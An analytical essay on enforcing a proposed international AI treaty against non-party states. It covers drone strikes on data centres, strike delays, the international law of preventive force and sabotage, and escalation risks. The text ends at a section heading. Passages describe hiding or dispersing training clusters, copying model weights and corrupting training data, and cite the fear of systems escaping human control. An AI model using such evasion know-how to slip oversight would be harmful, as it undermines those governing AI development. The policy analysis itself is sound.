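Iran could put an enrichment plant inside a mountain partly because centrifuges need little power, whereas AI chips need far more. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating site in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. If the site held only H100s, it would have roughly 900,000 of them, which could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour.

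Few countries outside a treaty could afford anything like that. The first gigawatt of a planned campus in Abu Dhabi will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The 10,000-chip cluster that could cross the same limit in three days would cost about a hundredth as much.

A data centre needs continuous power and cooling, but an interruption does less lasting harm than it can do to centrifuges. The 2021 blackout at Natanz damaged centrifuges, whereas a training run interrupted by a blackout usually loses only the work done since its last saved copy.

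The largest difference from a nuclear programme is that a trained AI model can be copied, whereas a country that loses enriched uranium has to enrich more. DeepSeek-V3 consists of 671 billion numbers, which take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary drive, so a government could keep copies in several cities. Two standard eight-chip servers, which the MIRI draft lets anyone hold undeclared, are enough to run the model. Destroying the training cluster after the run has finished would therefore not deprive the state of such a model. It would still limit how many copies the state could run at once, which matters if the state aims to put thousands of AIs to work on research.

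### Amazon in the Gulf

Early on 1 March 2026, a day after the second war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS confirmed the strikes within about two days and warned that recovery would take a long time, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

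AWS rents computing power to other organisations, so the damage affected people who had nothing to do with the war. About 60 of its services failed in the region on the first day (404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*). *Iran Struck AWS Facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the attacks disrupted banks, payment systems, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software. It also reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude and has not disclosed whether the attacks affected it.

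The buildings were still out of use in the autumn. AWS divides each region into zones, which are groups of data centres meant to keep working if another zone fails. In April Bahrain lost a second zone, and the whole region went offline. On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027 (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026)).

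AWS began advising its Bahrain customers to move after the March damage, and most had moved before the region failed in April, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel (*Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). The ride-hailing company Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced full service the next day (Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*).

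A training run could move just as easily if its owner had enough spare chips elsewhere. Amazon's customers could move to its other data centres around the world, whereas an isolated state might have no other data centre to use. But Amazon had little commercial reason to hurry back into a war zone, and a government that badly wanted its cluster might repair it faster.

### Yandex in Russia

Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres, in what Kyiv called retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, reports that two shut down completely and the third partially shut down. The first housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex develops its AI model, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026).

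This looked like a serious loss for Russian AI, and one unconfirmed report said the strikes had knocked out all three machines. On 26 October Yandex announced that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places, though they were not yet back online (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026)). It said it would use them to train models again. Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim.

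If it is true, the attacks deprived Yandex of two of the supercomputers for at least 18 days but destroyed none of their chips. Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* lists Nvidia A100 chips with a combined peak of about 70 petaflops. That is around 3,700 chips, or 1,200 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half weeks if they worked together. A source cited by Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) said that the three machines do not depend on one another, so they apparently don't need to be together.

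Ordinary users lost service here too. A start-up's dating app with 8,000 users was unreachable for at least a day, and the company could not reach its backup, which was also hosted by Yandex. Nobody was hurt at the first site, but a regional governor said that Ukraine's attacks had injured nine people. A coalition that disabled a mixed-use data centre would have to expect similar effects, regardless of how the law treats the civilians who depend on it.

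### Burying, scattering or exporting the chips

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, which seems right for the largest sites. A gigawatt cluster inside a mountain would still have to release about a gigawatt of heat outside it, so the rock might protect the chips but would do little to hide them.

The claim is weaker for smaller clusters. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in disused mines, old bunkers and caves. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about a hundredth as much power as the first phase in Abu Dhabi, and a determined government could probably cool it underground.

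The Emirati government is now considering several ways to protect the campus, which G42 leads and which was to have 5 gigawatts of capacity on a single site of 26 square kilometres. In September The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, that the later phases would probably be spread around the country. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and some underground construction, with mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* points out that burying the data centres would add to the cost of an already expensive project, but none of the reports says by how much.

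Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has mostly continued, despite some delays and much higher insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). But one consultant it quotes, who had called the region one of the strongest data-centre markets, now says "we need to wait and see". Private investors may be easier to deter than a government that regards its cluster as essential to its security.

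Spreading chips over several sites limits what one strike can do. Suppose a state divides 10,000 chips equally among ten sites, and slower connections between them halve the chips' efficiency. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take six days instead of three. If the coalition destroyed one site, the run would take only 11 per cent longer on the other nine. Each site would draw only about a megawatt, so satellites would probably not detect it.

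The loss of efficiency from dispersal would matter more for a much larger run. At 10²⁶ FLOP it would add about ten months, so the fear of a strike would delay the project even if nobody attacked. Dispersal also does little to conceal a giant project, since each of ten equal parts of the Abu Dhabi campus would still draw 500 megawatts.

A non-party might instead place its chips in another state outside the treaty. The coalition would then have to consider attacking a country whose government might not know what its tenant was computing. But the AWS strikes suggest foreign hosting gives limited protection. Iran hit an American company's buildings in the UAE and Bahrain, both of which host American forces. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments in the region not to give land, energy or money to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. A potential host might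 decide the rent wasn't worth that risk. The chips' owner would also have to trust the host not to confiscate them, either under pressure from the coalition or for its own benefit.

### How long a delay lasts

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a state has to replace. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, a result that takes N chips today will take

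N ÷ rᵗ

chips after t years, with the same training time. At a threefold improvement each year, a result that needed 10,000 chips needs

10,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 1,100

after two years. A strike that bought two years would therefore leave the coalition looking for a much smaller cluster. After six years the number would be 14, below the MIRI draft's threshold for declaring a cluster. Nobody knows whether the trend could last that long.

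A threefold yearly gain is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 per cent range of five to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the factor had reached about 4. However, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured gain appears only in very large training runs and that small models have improved far more slowly. If so, a state left with a small cluster would benefit less from new methods than the average implies.

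The delay also depends heavily on the size of the training run. If a strike destroyed 9,000 of a state's 10,000 chips and the state couldn't replace any of them, the state could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP on the remaining 1,000 in 29 days instead of three, a delay of less than four weeks. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the delay would be almost nine months.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the remaining chips eight years, so the state would finish sooner if it waited for better algorithms before starting. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, its best plan would be to wait about two years and then train for 11 months. It would finish roughly two years later than without the strike. The table gives the same calculation for other rates of improvement, assuming that the state starts at the best moment.

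| Annual improvement in algorithms | Chips needed after two years, from 10,000 | Delay to a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 7 years |
| 1.3 times | 5,900 | 6 years |
| 1.8 times | 3,100 | 3½ years |
| 3 times | 1,100 | 2 years |
| 4 times | 630 | 20 months |
| 5.3 times | 360 | 17 months |

The 1.3 is an invented figure for a world in which a treaty has stopped most research but people outside it continue. Slowing research that much would lengthen the delay from two years to six. At the threefold rate, destroying 9,900 chips instead of 9,000 would lengthen it only to about four. A research halt could therefore help the coalition more than a more destructive attack would, and it would not involve bombing anyone.

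Scher and colleagues expect that by the time a treaty came into force, a model trained at their 10²⁴ limit would be more capable than one trained at that scale today, perhaps much more. Their proposed ban on research could slow further gains, because if the United States and China both joined, it would cover most of the people now developing new methods. AI systems that do research could still speed up progress, even where few human researchers remain.

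### Weeks or years

The coalition would gain most against a state that had imported all its chips, kept them at one site and lost them before it finished training. Such a state couldn't make replacements, so the coalition would only have to keep new chips from reaching it. Even then, if the state in the example above smuggled in just another 1,000 chips soon after the strike, the delay would shrink from two years to about a year and a half.

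Disabling a data centre could gain the coalition almost no time against a state with its own chip factories. Based on rough figures for Huawei's shipments in early 2026, Chinese production would replace 9,000 lost H100-equivalents in nine days. Finding a suitable building and connecting the power would take longer, unless the government had already prepared a second site. To gain years, the coalition would also have to disable the factories, which would require a much larger attack.

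What a strike achieves depends as much on the stage of the training run as on the supply of chips. A strike before the run starts can delay it by the full time it takes to assemble another cluster. If the strike comes partway through, the developer can resume from a saved copy once it has new machines. After the model is finished, the coalition would have to find and destroy every copy of the weights, and it could never be sure that it had. Developers routinely make backups, so a strike that relies on there being no copies would almost have to come before there were any weights worth copying.

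## Would international law permit these measures?

A coalition that bombed an unregistered cluster on its own initiative would probably break international law. The UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and training an AI model is not an attack. The legal case for a strike is weakest before the training run starts, which is when a strike would gain the most time. The coalition could lawfully refuse to sell chips to a state outside the treaty and could impose most kinds of sanctions on it. Sabotage is harder to classify, and its legality depends largely on whether it causes physical damage.

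### What a treaty can do to a state that never joined

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the rules for treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts most of it as customary law, the unwritten law that states make by following a practice they regard as binding. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only if the treaty's members intend it to and the state expressly accepts in writing. A non-party that owns 10,000 undeclared chips therefore breaches no obligation under the MIRI treaty.

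A state may consent to foreign force on its territory, so treaty members could agree in advance not to object if others disabled their clusters. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop atrocities. Members can also promise, as they do in Article XII, not to treat each other's strikes on outsiders as aggression. But only an outsider can waive its own right not to be attacked.

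If a state withdraws but keeps the clusters that the MIRI drafts require it to give up before leaving, it has broken an obligation it accepted, and it remains responsible for the breach after it leaves. The breach gives members a legal ground for penalties but doesn't clearly give them one for force, since a state can generally revoke its consent to foreign military action.

Article 53 of the Convention could do more damage to the treaty itself. It voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. A peremptory norm is a rule so basic that states can't contract out of it, and the ban on aggression is a standard example. Under Article 44, the whole treaty is then void, so an unlawful licence for air strikes could void the chip register and the inspections too. A court would probably avoid that result by reading Article XII as permitting only what the Charter permits.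 The drafters could make this reading much easier by adding to Article XII a phrase like the one in Article X, where they tell members to gather intelligence "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".

Article 103 of the Charter has a milder effect. When a state's Charter duties conflict with its duties under another treaty, the Charter duties prevail, but the other treaty remains in force. A member could not use Article XII to justify an otherwise illegal strike, and another member that thought the strike was illegal could disregard its promise not to impede the strike.

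### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on it must report to the Security Council immediately. The Carnegie Endowment's *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026) stresses that the burden of justification falls on the state using force. The Council itself decides whether there is a threat to the peace (Article 39) and can then order sanctions (Article 41) or authorise force (Article 42).

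The ban also covers threats, which complicates proposals that rely on deterrence. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) reasoned that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. A government that announced a MAIM policy might therefore break the law even if it never attacked a data centre. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is also void if it was obtained through an illegal threat of force, so a state that joined the AI treaty to avoid air strikes might later claim that it had never been a member. This risk seems small in practice, since other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have treated Syria's membership as valid although Syria joined under threat of American air strikes.

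### How close does an attack have to be?

The usual test for striking first comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and burned the boat, which was carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, said that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

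Lawyers call force pre-emptive when it is used against an imminent attack, and preventive when it is used against a danger that may arise later. The MIRI drafters use the word "pre-emptive", but the trigger in their Article XII is work aimed at ASI that is under way or imminent. An attack on anyone might be years away, or might never come. Most Protective Actions would therefore be preventive in the ordinary legal sense.

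Lawyers disagree about how far the Charter allows even pre-emptive force. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell takes Article 51 literally and rules out force against an attack that hasn't begun. Karnavas, in *THE ISRAELI STRIKE ON IRAN*, quotes a 1986 dissent by the ICJ judge Stephen Schwebel, who denied that Article 51 had removed the older customary right of self-defence. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, finds broad agreement that a state may act on clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future.

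A broader reading gives less weight to how soon the attack would come and more to its severity and whether the defender will have another chance to stop it. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* attributes this "last window of opportunity" view to Israel, Britain and Australia. Britain and Australia based their versions on principles for attacks by terrorist groups, which Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, published in 2012. His factors include the probability of an attack, its likely scale, and the likelihood of a later chance to act with less harm to bystanders.

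The State Department's legal adviser defended this reading in an April 2026 memorandum on the Iran war, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces. He argues that the last effective chance to protect a population from a hostile state's nuclear missile may come before that state has the weapon, so requiring a state to wait would make self-defence futile. The reasoning easily applies to AI, where a government that waits may find that the models have already been copied or that a rival can already block sabotage.

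Gill replies that such a reading would make self-defence virtually the same as preventive war. At a minimum, he would want persuasive evidence that the other state can launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it has taken concrete steps to prepare one, and that only force would stop it. This seems right, because if a large enough catastrophe can make up for any lack of evidence that someone plans to cause it, a frightened government can justify almost any strike.

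Even the broader reading of self-defence doesn't cover the case where MIRI most needs it. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that a government will lose control of a superintelligence. Self-defence is a response to an attack by somebody, and a government that loses control isn't attacking its neighbours, just as the Soviet Union wasn't attacking Sweden when fallout from Chernobyl landed there in 1986.

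The legal plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking a rule to avert a grave and imminent peril, fits accidents better. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker wrecked outside its waters, to burn off the oil, and no government protested. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the ICJ accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but the peril from ASI is hardly either. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the standard statement of these rules, also exclude necessity as an excuse for breaching a peremptory norm. Necessity might excuse the coalition for seizing a shipment, but probably not for bombing another country.

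### An idle cluster, a banned run and a system close to ASI

The table applies the mainstream reading and the broader one to an air strike without Security Council authority.

| Situation | If an attack must be imminent | If scale and the last chance count |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared cluster standing idle | Unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Prohibited training run under way | Unlawful | Unlawful for most runs; arguable with strong evidence of a planned attack |
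| System that appears close to ASI | Lawful only if its owner is about to attack with it | Arguable if its owner has hostile plans; doubtful if the danger is an accident |

An idle cluster of 10,000 chips is evidence only of capacity, though a hawkish member could argue that it is already an emergency because it could finish a banned run so quickly. States may own nuclear missiles that could destroy a neighbour within an hour, and the neighbour has no right to bomb them merely because they exist. A cluster that might be used to build something dangerous is an even weaker justification for force.

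The argument that this is the last chance to act becomes stronger once a banned run begins, because a finished model can be copied and hidden. The argument about scale is still weak, since a state could exceed the draft treaty's limit and produce a model no more dangerous than a chatbot. To make a respectable case, the coalition would need evidence of the model's purpose, such as an intercepted plan to use it against other countries' nuclear forces, and would have to show that no milder measure would stop the run in time.

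The legal case is strongest against a system close to ASI whose owner intends to use it against rivals. Evidence may also be hardest to get in this case, because the coalition would have to establish both what the system could do and what its owner intended. Even with that evidence, under O'Connell's reading the coalition would have to wait for the attack to begin, which might be too late for any defense. A coalition that believed MIRI's account of the danger would almost certainly strike even if the law did not permit it.

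### How states have reacted to preventive strikes

On 19 June 1981, 12 days after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487. It condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors, but imposed no penalty. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes the American position that one state's capacity to destroy another did not by itself justify defensive force. However, the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the Council that her government's legal judgement was based solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. On that reasoning, a coalition that had tried peaceful means would have a stronger case for using force.

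Gill denies that the near silence after al Kibar made such raids lawful. A new customary rule forms only if states accept it as law, and Israel hadn't offered them a legal argument to accept. But he accepts that some illegal uses of force escape serious condemnation, and lists al Kibar as a possible example, along with the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999. In his view, such tolerance requires that a negotiated settlement was practically impossible and that the attacker used no more force than the emergency required.

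Other states might well tolerate a strike on one isolated building by a coalition that had first spent months negotiating. But states tolerate such acts as rare exceptions, and the MIRI treaty would make them a policy, announced in advance and open to every member. Governments that would tolerate a single strike might object to that policy.

The United States has usually avoided claiming a right of preventive self-defence. Just Security notes that the US justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by arguing that Iraq had breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

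The strikes on Iran divided governments much more than the strike on Osirak had. In June 2025, China called the American attacks a serious violation of international law, and Pakistan said they violated all its norms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Iran told the Security Council in a letter that the American claim of collective self-defence was legally unfounded (United Nations, 2025). But France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, as Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany noted in Just Security. Britain told the Security Council that the United States had acted to alleviate a threat, but did not say whether the action was lawful.

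The pattern was similar when the second war began in February 2026. Canada and Australia supported the American action, while Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the attack and Iran's retaliation, as WBHM's *Here’s how world leaders are reacting to the US-Israel strikes on Iran* reports. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, rejected what he called unilateral military action, according to Shafaq News' *World powers split over US-Israel strikes, Iran retaliation*.

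Legal scholars were less divided. A petition on Völkerrechtsblog called both the Israeli and American strikes of 2025 illegal. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that Iran was not about to attack in 2026 even on the broadest understanding of imminence. Rosa Freedman, a law professor at the University of Reading, was among the dissenters. She told DW that the strikes had to be judged against Iran's decades of threats and the wider purposes of the United Nations.

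The arguments Israel and the United States made for attacking Iran would be of limited use to an AI coalition. Israel didn't expressly invoke self-defence in its June 2025 letter to the Security Council, according to Just Security. In its 2026 memorandum, the State Department expressly declined to rely on imminence. It argued that the United States and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran, so they didn't need to justify each new round of fighting. Critics reply that a ceasefire had ended the earlier round and that an existing conflict doesn't make the decision to use force lawful. Either way, the argument wouldn't apply to a non-party that the coalition had never fought.

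In a 2026 essay, Shany and Cohen suggested that the mild Western reactions to the US and Israeli attacks on Iran might point towards a new right of self-preservation. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, published by Just Security, answers that neither attacker had stated a rule that it would let other states use. The MIRI treaty would state such a rule, which makes it a more serious attempt to change the law than anything the United States or Israel has said about Iran. If nearly every country ratified Article XII, that would be strong evidence that the law had changed. Gill thinks all states, or an overwhelming majority, would have to accept a new exception to the ban on force. China, as a founding member, would first have to reconsider its own position.

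### Sanctions, countermeasures and seizures

A state that stops trading with another usually breaks no general rule of international law. The ICJ found in 1986 that the American embargo on Nicaragua didn't violate customary law, though it did breach the two countries' friendship treaty. Visa bans and aid cuts are normally lawful too.

Trade treaties are a bigger obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban exports to one another or discriminate against one another. They may depart from these promises to protect what they consider their essential security interests in certain cases, including during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government judges this for itself. In 2019, a WTO panel ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia disagreed, holding that it could check whether an emergency existed.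 A coalition would have a good case that a cluster of 100,000 chips creates an emergency, but might struggle to argue the same for 20 chips. Losing would matter less than it once did, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 and governments have since stalled rulings by appealing to it.

Some sanctions, such as seizing a central bank's reserves, would normally be illegal, but a state may use them as countermeasures to push another state to stop breaking the law. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures must be proportionate and may never involve force. They also require the target state to have done something unlawful, and a state does not act unlawfully by building a cluster contrary to the rules of a treaty it hasn't joined.

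The coalition might find the necessary breach in customary law, which requires every state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't seriously harm other countries. A tribunal applied this duty in 1941 to fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Training a system that might escape human control could plausibly breach the same duty if done without serious safeguards. But no court has applied the duty to AI, and the coalition would have to prove a danger that experts still dispute.

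Seizing chips in transit is easy to justify in a member's own ports and airports, where its customs law applies. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the country where it is registered. Warships may board it without that country's consent on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, but not for carrying computer chips. The coalition could sign boarding agreements in advance with the countries that register the most ships, as the United States has done with Panama and Liberia for weapons cargoes. A state controls its own airspace and can require a suspicious cargo flight to land, but it may not shoot down a civil aircraft that refuses.

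### When sabotage counts as force

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen are among the few lawyers who have written about attacking an AI project to stop its development. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, they consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI. They conclude that China's research is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States can't claim self-defence. In most cases the research isn't illegal interference either, which rules out countermeasures. But they think carefully designed sabotage, such as corrupting training data, could stay below every legal threshold.

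The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding guide by a group of international lawyers, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. It suggests weighing factors such as how severe and immediate the effects are and how directly the operation caused them. Operations that cause physical damage usually qualify. The first edition reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force, because it destroyed centrifuges, but split over whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack, which would have let Iran respond with force in self-defence. Corn and Jensen point out that no state, including Iran, has publicly called Stuxnet a use of force, though the attackers had no reason to do so.

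By this standard, an operation that burned out thousands of chips would probably count as force, and one that spoiled a week of calculations probably would not. An operation that kept a cluster offline for months without damaging it is harder to classify. France has said that a cyber operation can count as force without causing physical damage.

Sabotage below the level of force can still be illegal intervention if it coerces a state in matters it has the right to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say this depends on the purpose of the operation. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's choices, that could be coercion. A coalition would find it hard to avoid coercion, since its whole aim would be to make a non-party give up a project. The public statement of purpose that Article XII requires would also help the target prove coercion. States disagree about whether merely breaking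 into another country's computers violates its sovereignty. Britain has said there is no separate rule against violating sovereignty in this way, while France and several others believe there is.

*Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) proposes that international law should govern the development of disruptive military technologies before any war begins. Such a law might give other states a say over dangerous research. Under existing law, they have very little say unless they can show a risk of serious cross-border harm.

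### Is a data centre a lawful target?

Once a state uses armed force against another, the law of armed conflict applies to both sides, whether or not the first use of force was lawful. According to a Just Security analysis, Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres began an armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A coalition that bombed a cluster in a non-party state would likewise be in an armed conflict with that state, even if the coalition called the strike a Protective Action.

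Attackers may aim only at military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't ratified the Protocol, but this test is widely accepted as customary law. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept (2026) that data centres used solely or primarily for military work may be targeted, including those that support the Pentagon's main cloud contract. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is more cautious about shared commercial sites. It accepts that a data centre that supports military AI can be a military objective in some circumstances, but finds that the public record doesn't establish that Iran's strikes were lawful.

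Suppose a private company in a state outside the treaty is training a civilian model that could escape its control. This is the cluster MIRI fears most, but it might not be a lawful target. It contributes nothing to military action, and destroying it might save many lives without giving anyone a military advantage. The answer would change if the government planned to turn the model against its rivals, because the test for a military objective covers an object's intended future use. But if the danger is purely an accident, the building looks like a civilian object. The law gives dams and nuclear power stations special protection because an attack could release dangerous forces, but it has no category of civilian objects that anyone may destroy because they are dangerous.

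Even when the target is a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions and must not proceed if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Members of the MIRI treaty would still have to follow these rules, although Article XII makes the protection of civilians subject to "mission requirements".

It is unclear how to count the loss of digital services. A 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought data was not an "object" in the legal sense, so deleting those pages might not count as damage to civilian objects. Deaths in a hospital that lost its computers would certainly count. Before striking a mixed-use data centre, a coalition would therefore have to find out who depended on it, which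 an outside government may not be able to do in a few days.

### The Security Council route

The Security Council, unlike the AI treaty, can impose obligations on states that have not joined the treaty, because every UN member has agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council ordered all states to register their large clusters, non-parties to the treaty would have to comply.

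The closest precedent is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from April 2004. It required every state, whether or not it had joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to deny those weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups and to control exports of related materials. Some governments complained that the Council was legislating for the whole world. A similar resolution on AI could require states to register private companies' clusters and track their chips. It would have to go further than Resolution 1540 to limit governments' own clusters.

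Scher and colleagues cite the 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent. Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed them, is a model for dealing with a single state. It also ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and demanded that it return to the NPT. But the Council expressly acted under Article 41, which covers only measures short of force, and its authority came from the Charter rather than the NPT. The resolution is therefore a good precedent for Council sanctions, but not for air strikes by treaty members.

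The Security Council acted quickly when it adopted Resolution 1718 five days after North Korea's nuclear test, but a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a banned training run in three days. The Council could save time by passing a standing resolution when the AI treaty came into force, authorising specified measures as soon as inspectors certified a violation or a state refused to admit them. The resolution could also authorise force under Article 42, which would solve most of the coalition's problems with Article 2(4).

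The veto limits what the Security Council can authorise. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. If the United States and China led the coalition, Russia, Britain or France could still block measures against itself or a friendly state. A permanent member can also withdraw its support after sanctions have begun. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the North Korean sanctions, although it had voted for those sanctions in 2006.

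When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under a 1950 procedure called Uniting for Peace. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* finds it plausible that the Assembly could support the use of force this way, though some lawyers doubt that the Assembly's support can make force lawful. A resolution would need a two-thirds majority, or 129 votes if all 193 members voted. A coalition as large as Scher and colleagues expect would have those votes, but the Assembly can only recommend measures, so the non-party would have no duty to obey.

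## Could enforcement start a larger war?

Even if the Security Council authorised a strike, the target state could retaliate, or an ally could fight on its behalf. The coalition could also bomb an innocent state because of false intelligence, and a state that expected an attack could rush to finish or hide its project. If the target or its protector has nuclear weapons, then retaliation, an ally's intervention or a mistaken strike could end in a nuclear war.

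### Four routes to a wider war

A state could retaliate against anything valuable within its reach. Coalition members would own most of the world's large data centres, many of them publicly listed, and Iranian drones put Amazon's sites in the Gulf out of use for months. A nuclear-armed state could do far more damage. It might also mistake a limited attack for the start of an attempt to disarm it, especially if hackers had already disrupted its networks. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker nuclear states might hand launch decisions to computers, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Such a mistake could then lead to a launch before anyone had time to correct it.

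Whether an ally would defend a targeted state depends on which powers stay outside the treaty. If the United States and China both joined, Russia would be the main nuclear-armed protector left outside, with defence treaties covering Belarus and, since 2024, North Korea. Pakistan signed a mutual defence pact with Saudi Arabia in September 2025, but it is unclear whether the pact covers nuclear weapons. Most other countries would have no nuclear protector outside the treaty, so American and Chinese membership would probably do more to prevent allies from intervening than any of the treaty's clauses.

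If the coalition bombs an innocent state by mistake, that state has strong reason to retaliate, and other governments would be more likely to help it. Rendall and colleagues describe how secret sabotage could also lead to war. A state may enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

A government that expects an attack next month has a reason to start training immediately, copy the model to several cities and skip the safety tests, whether or not nuclear weapons are involved. If MIRI is right about the risks of superintelligence, this rush could be more dangerous than retaliation, because the threat of attack would make the project it was meant to prevent even less safe.

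### Iran's two responses

Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, has retaliated twice since June 2025. During the 12-day war that month, it fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. Its retaliation against the United States was much milder. On 23 June, the day after American bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on Iran, it fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iran had given warning, and nobody died. President Trump publicly thanked Iran for the notice and announced a ceasefire within hours.

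When the second war began eight months later, Iran also hit countries that had not started it, including the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Its restraint at Al Udeid had helped end one round of fighting but hadn't prevented the next, and a government in that position has less reason to be restrained again. A coalition that planned to bomb a cluster and later its replacement should therefore not assume the second response will resemble the first.

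Russia and China condemned the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 but didn't fight for Iran, which had no defence treaty with either. The case is therefore evidence of how a state retaliates when it has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally committed to defending it. A coalition can learn little from it about how North Korea would respond.

### China, 1963–64

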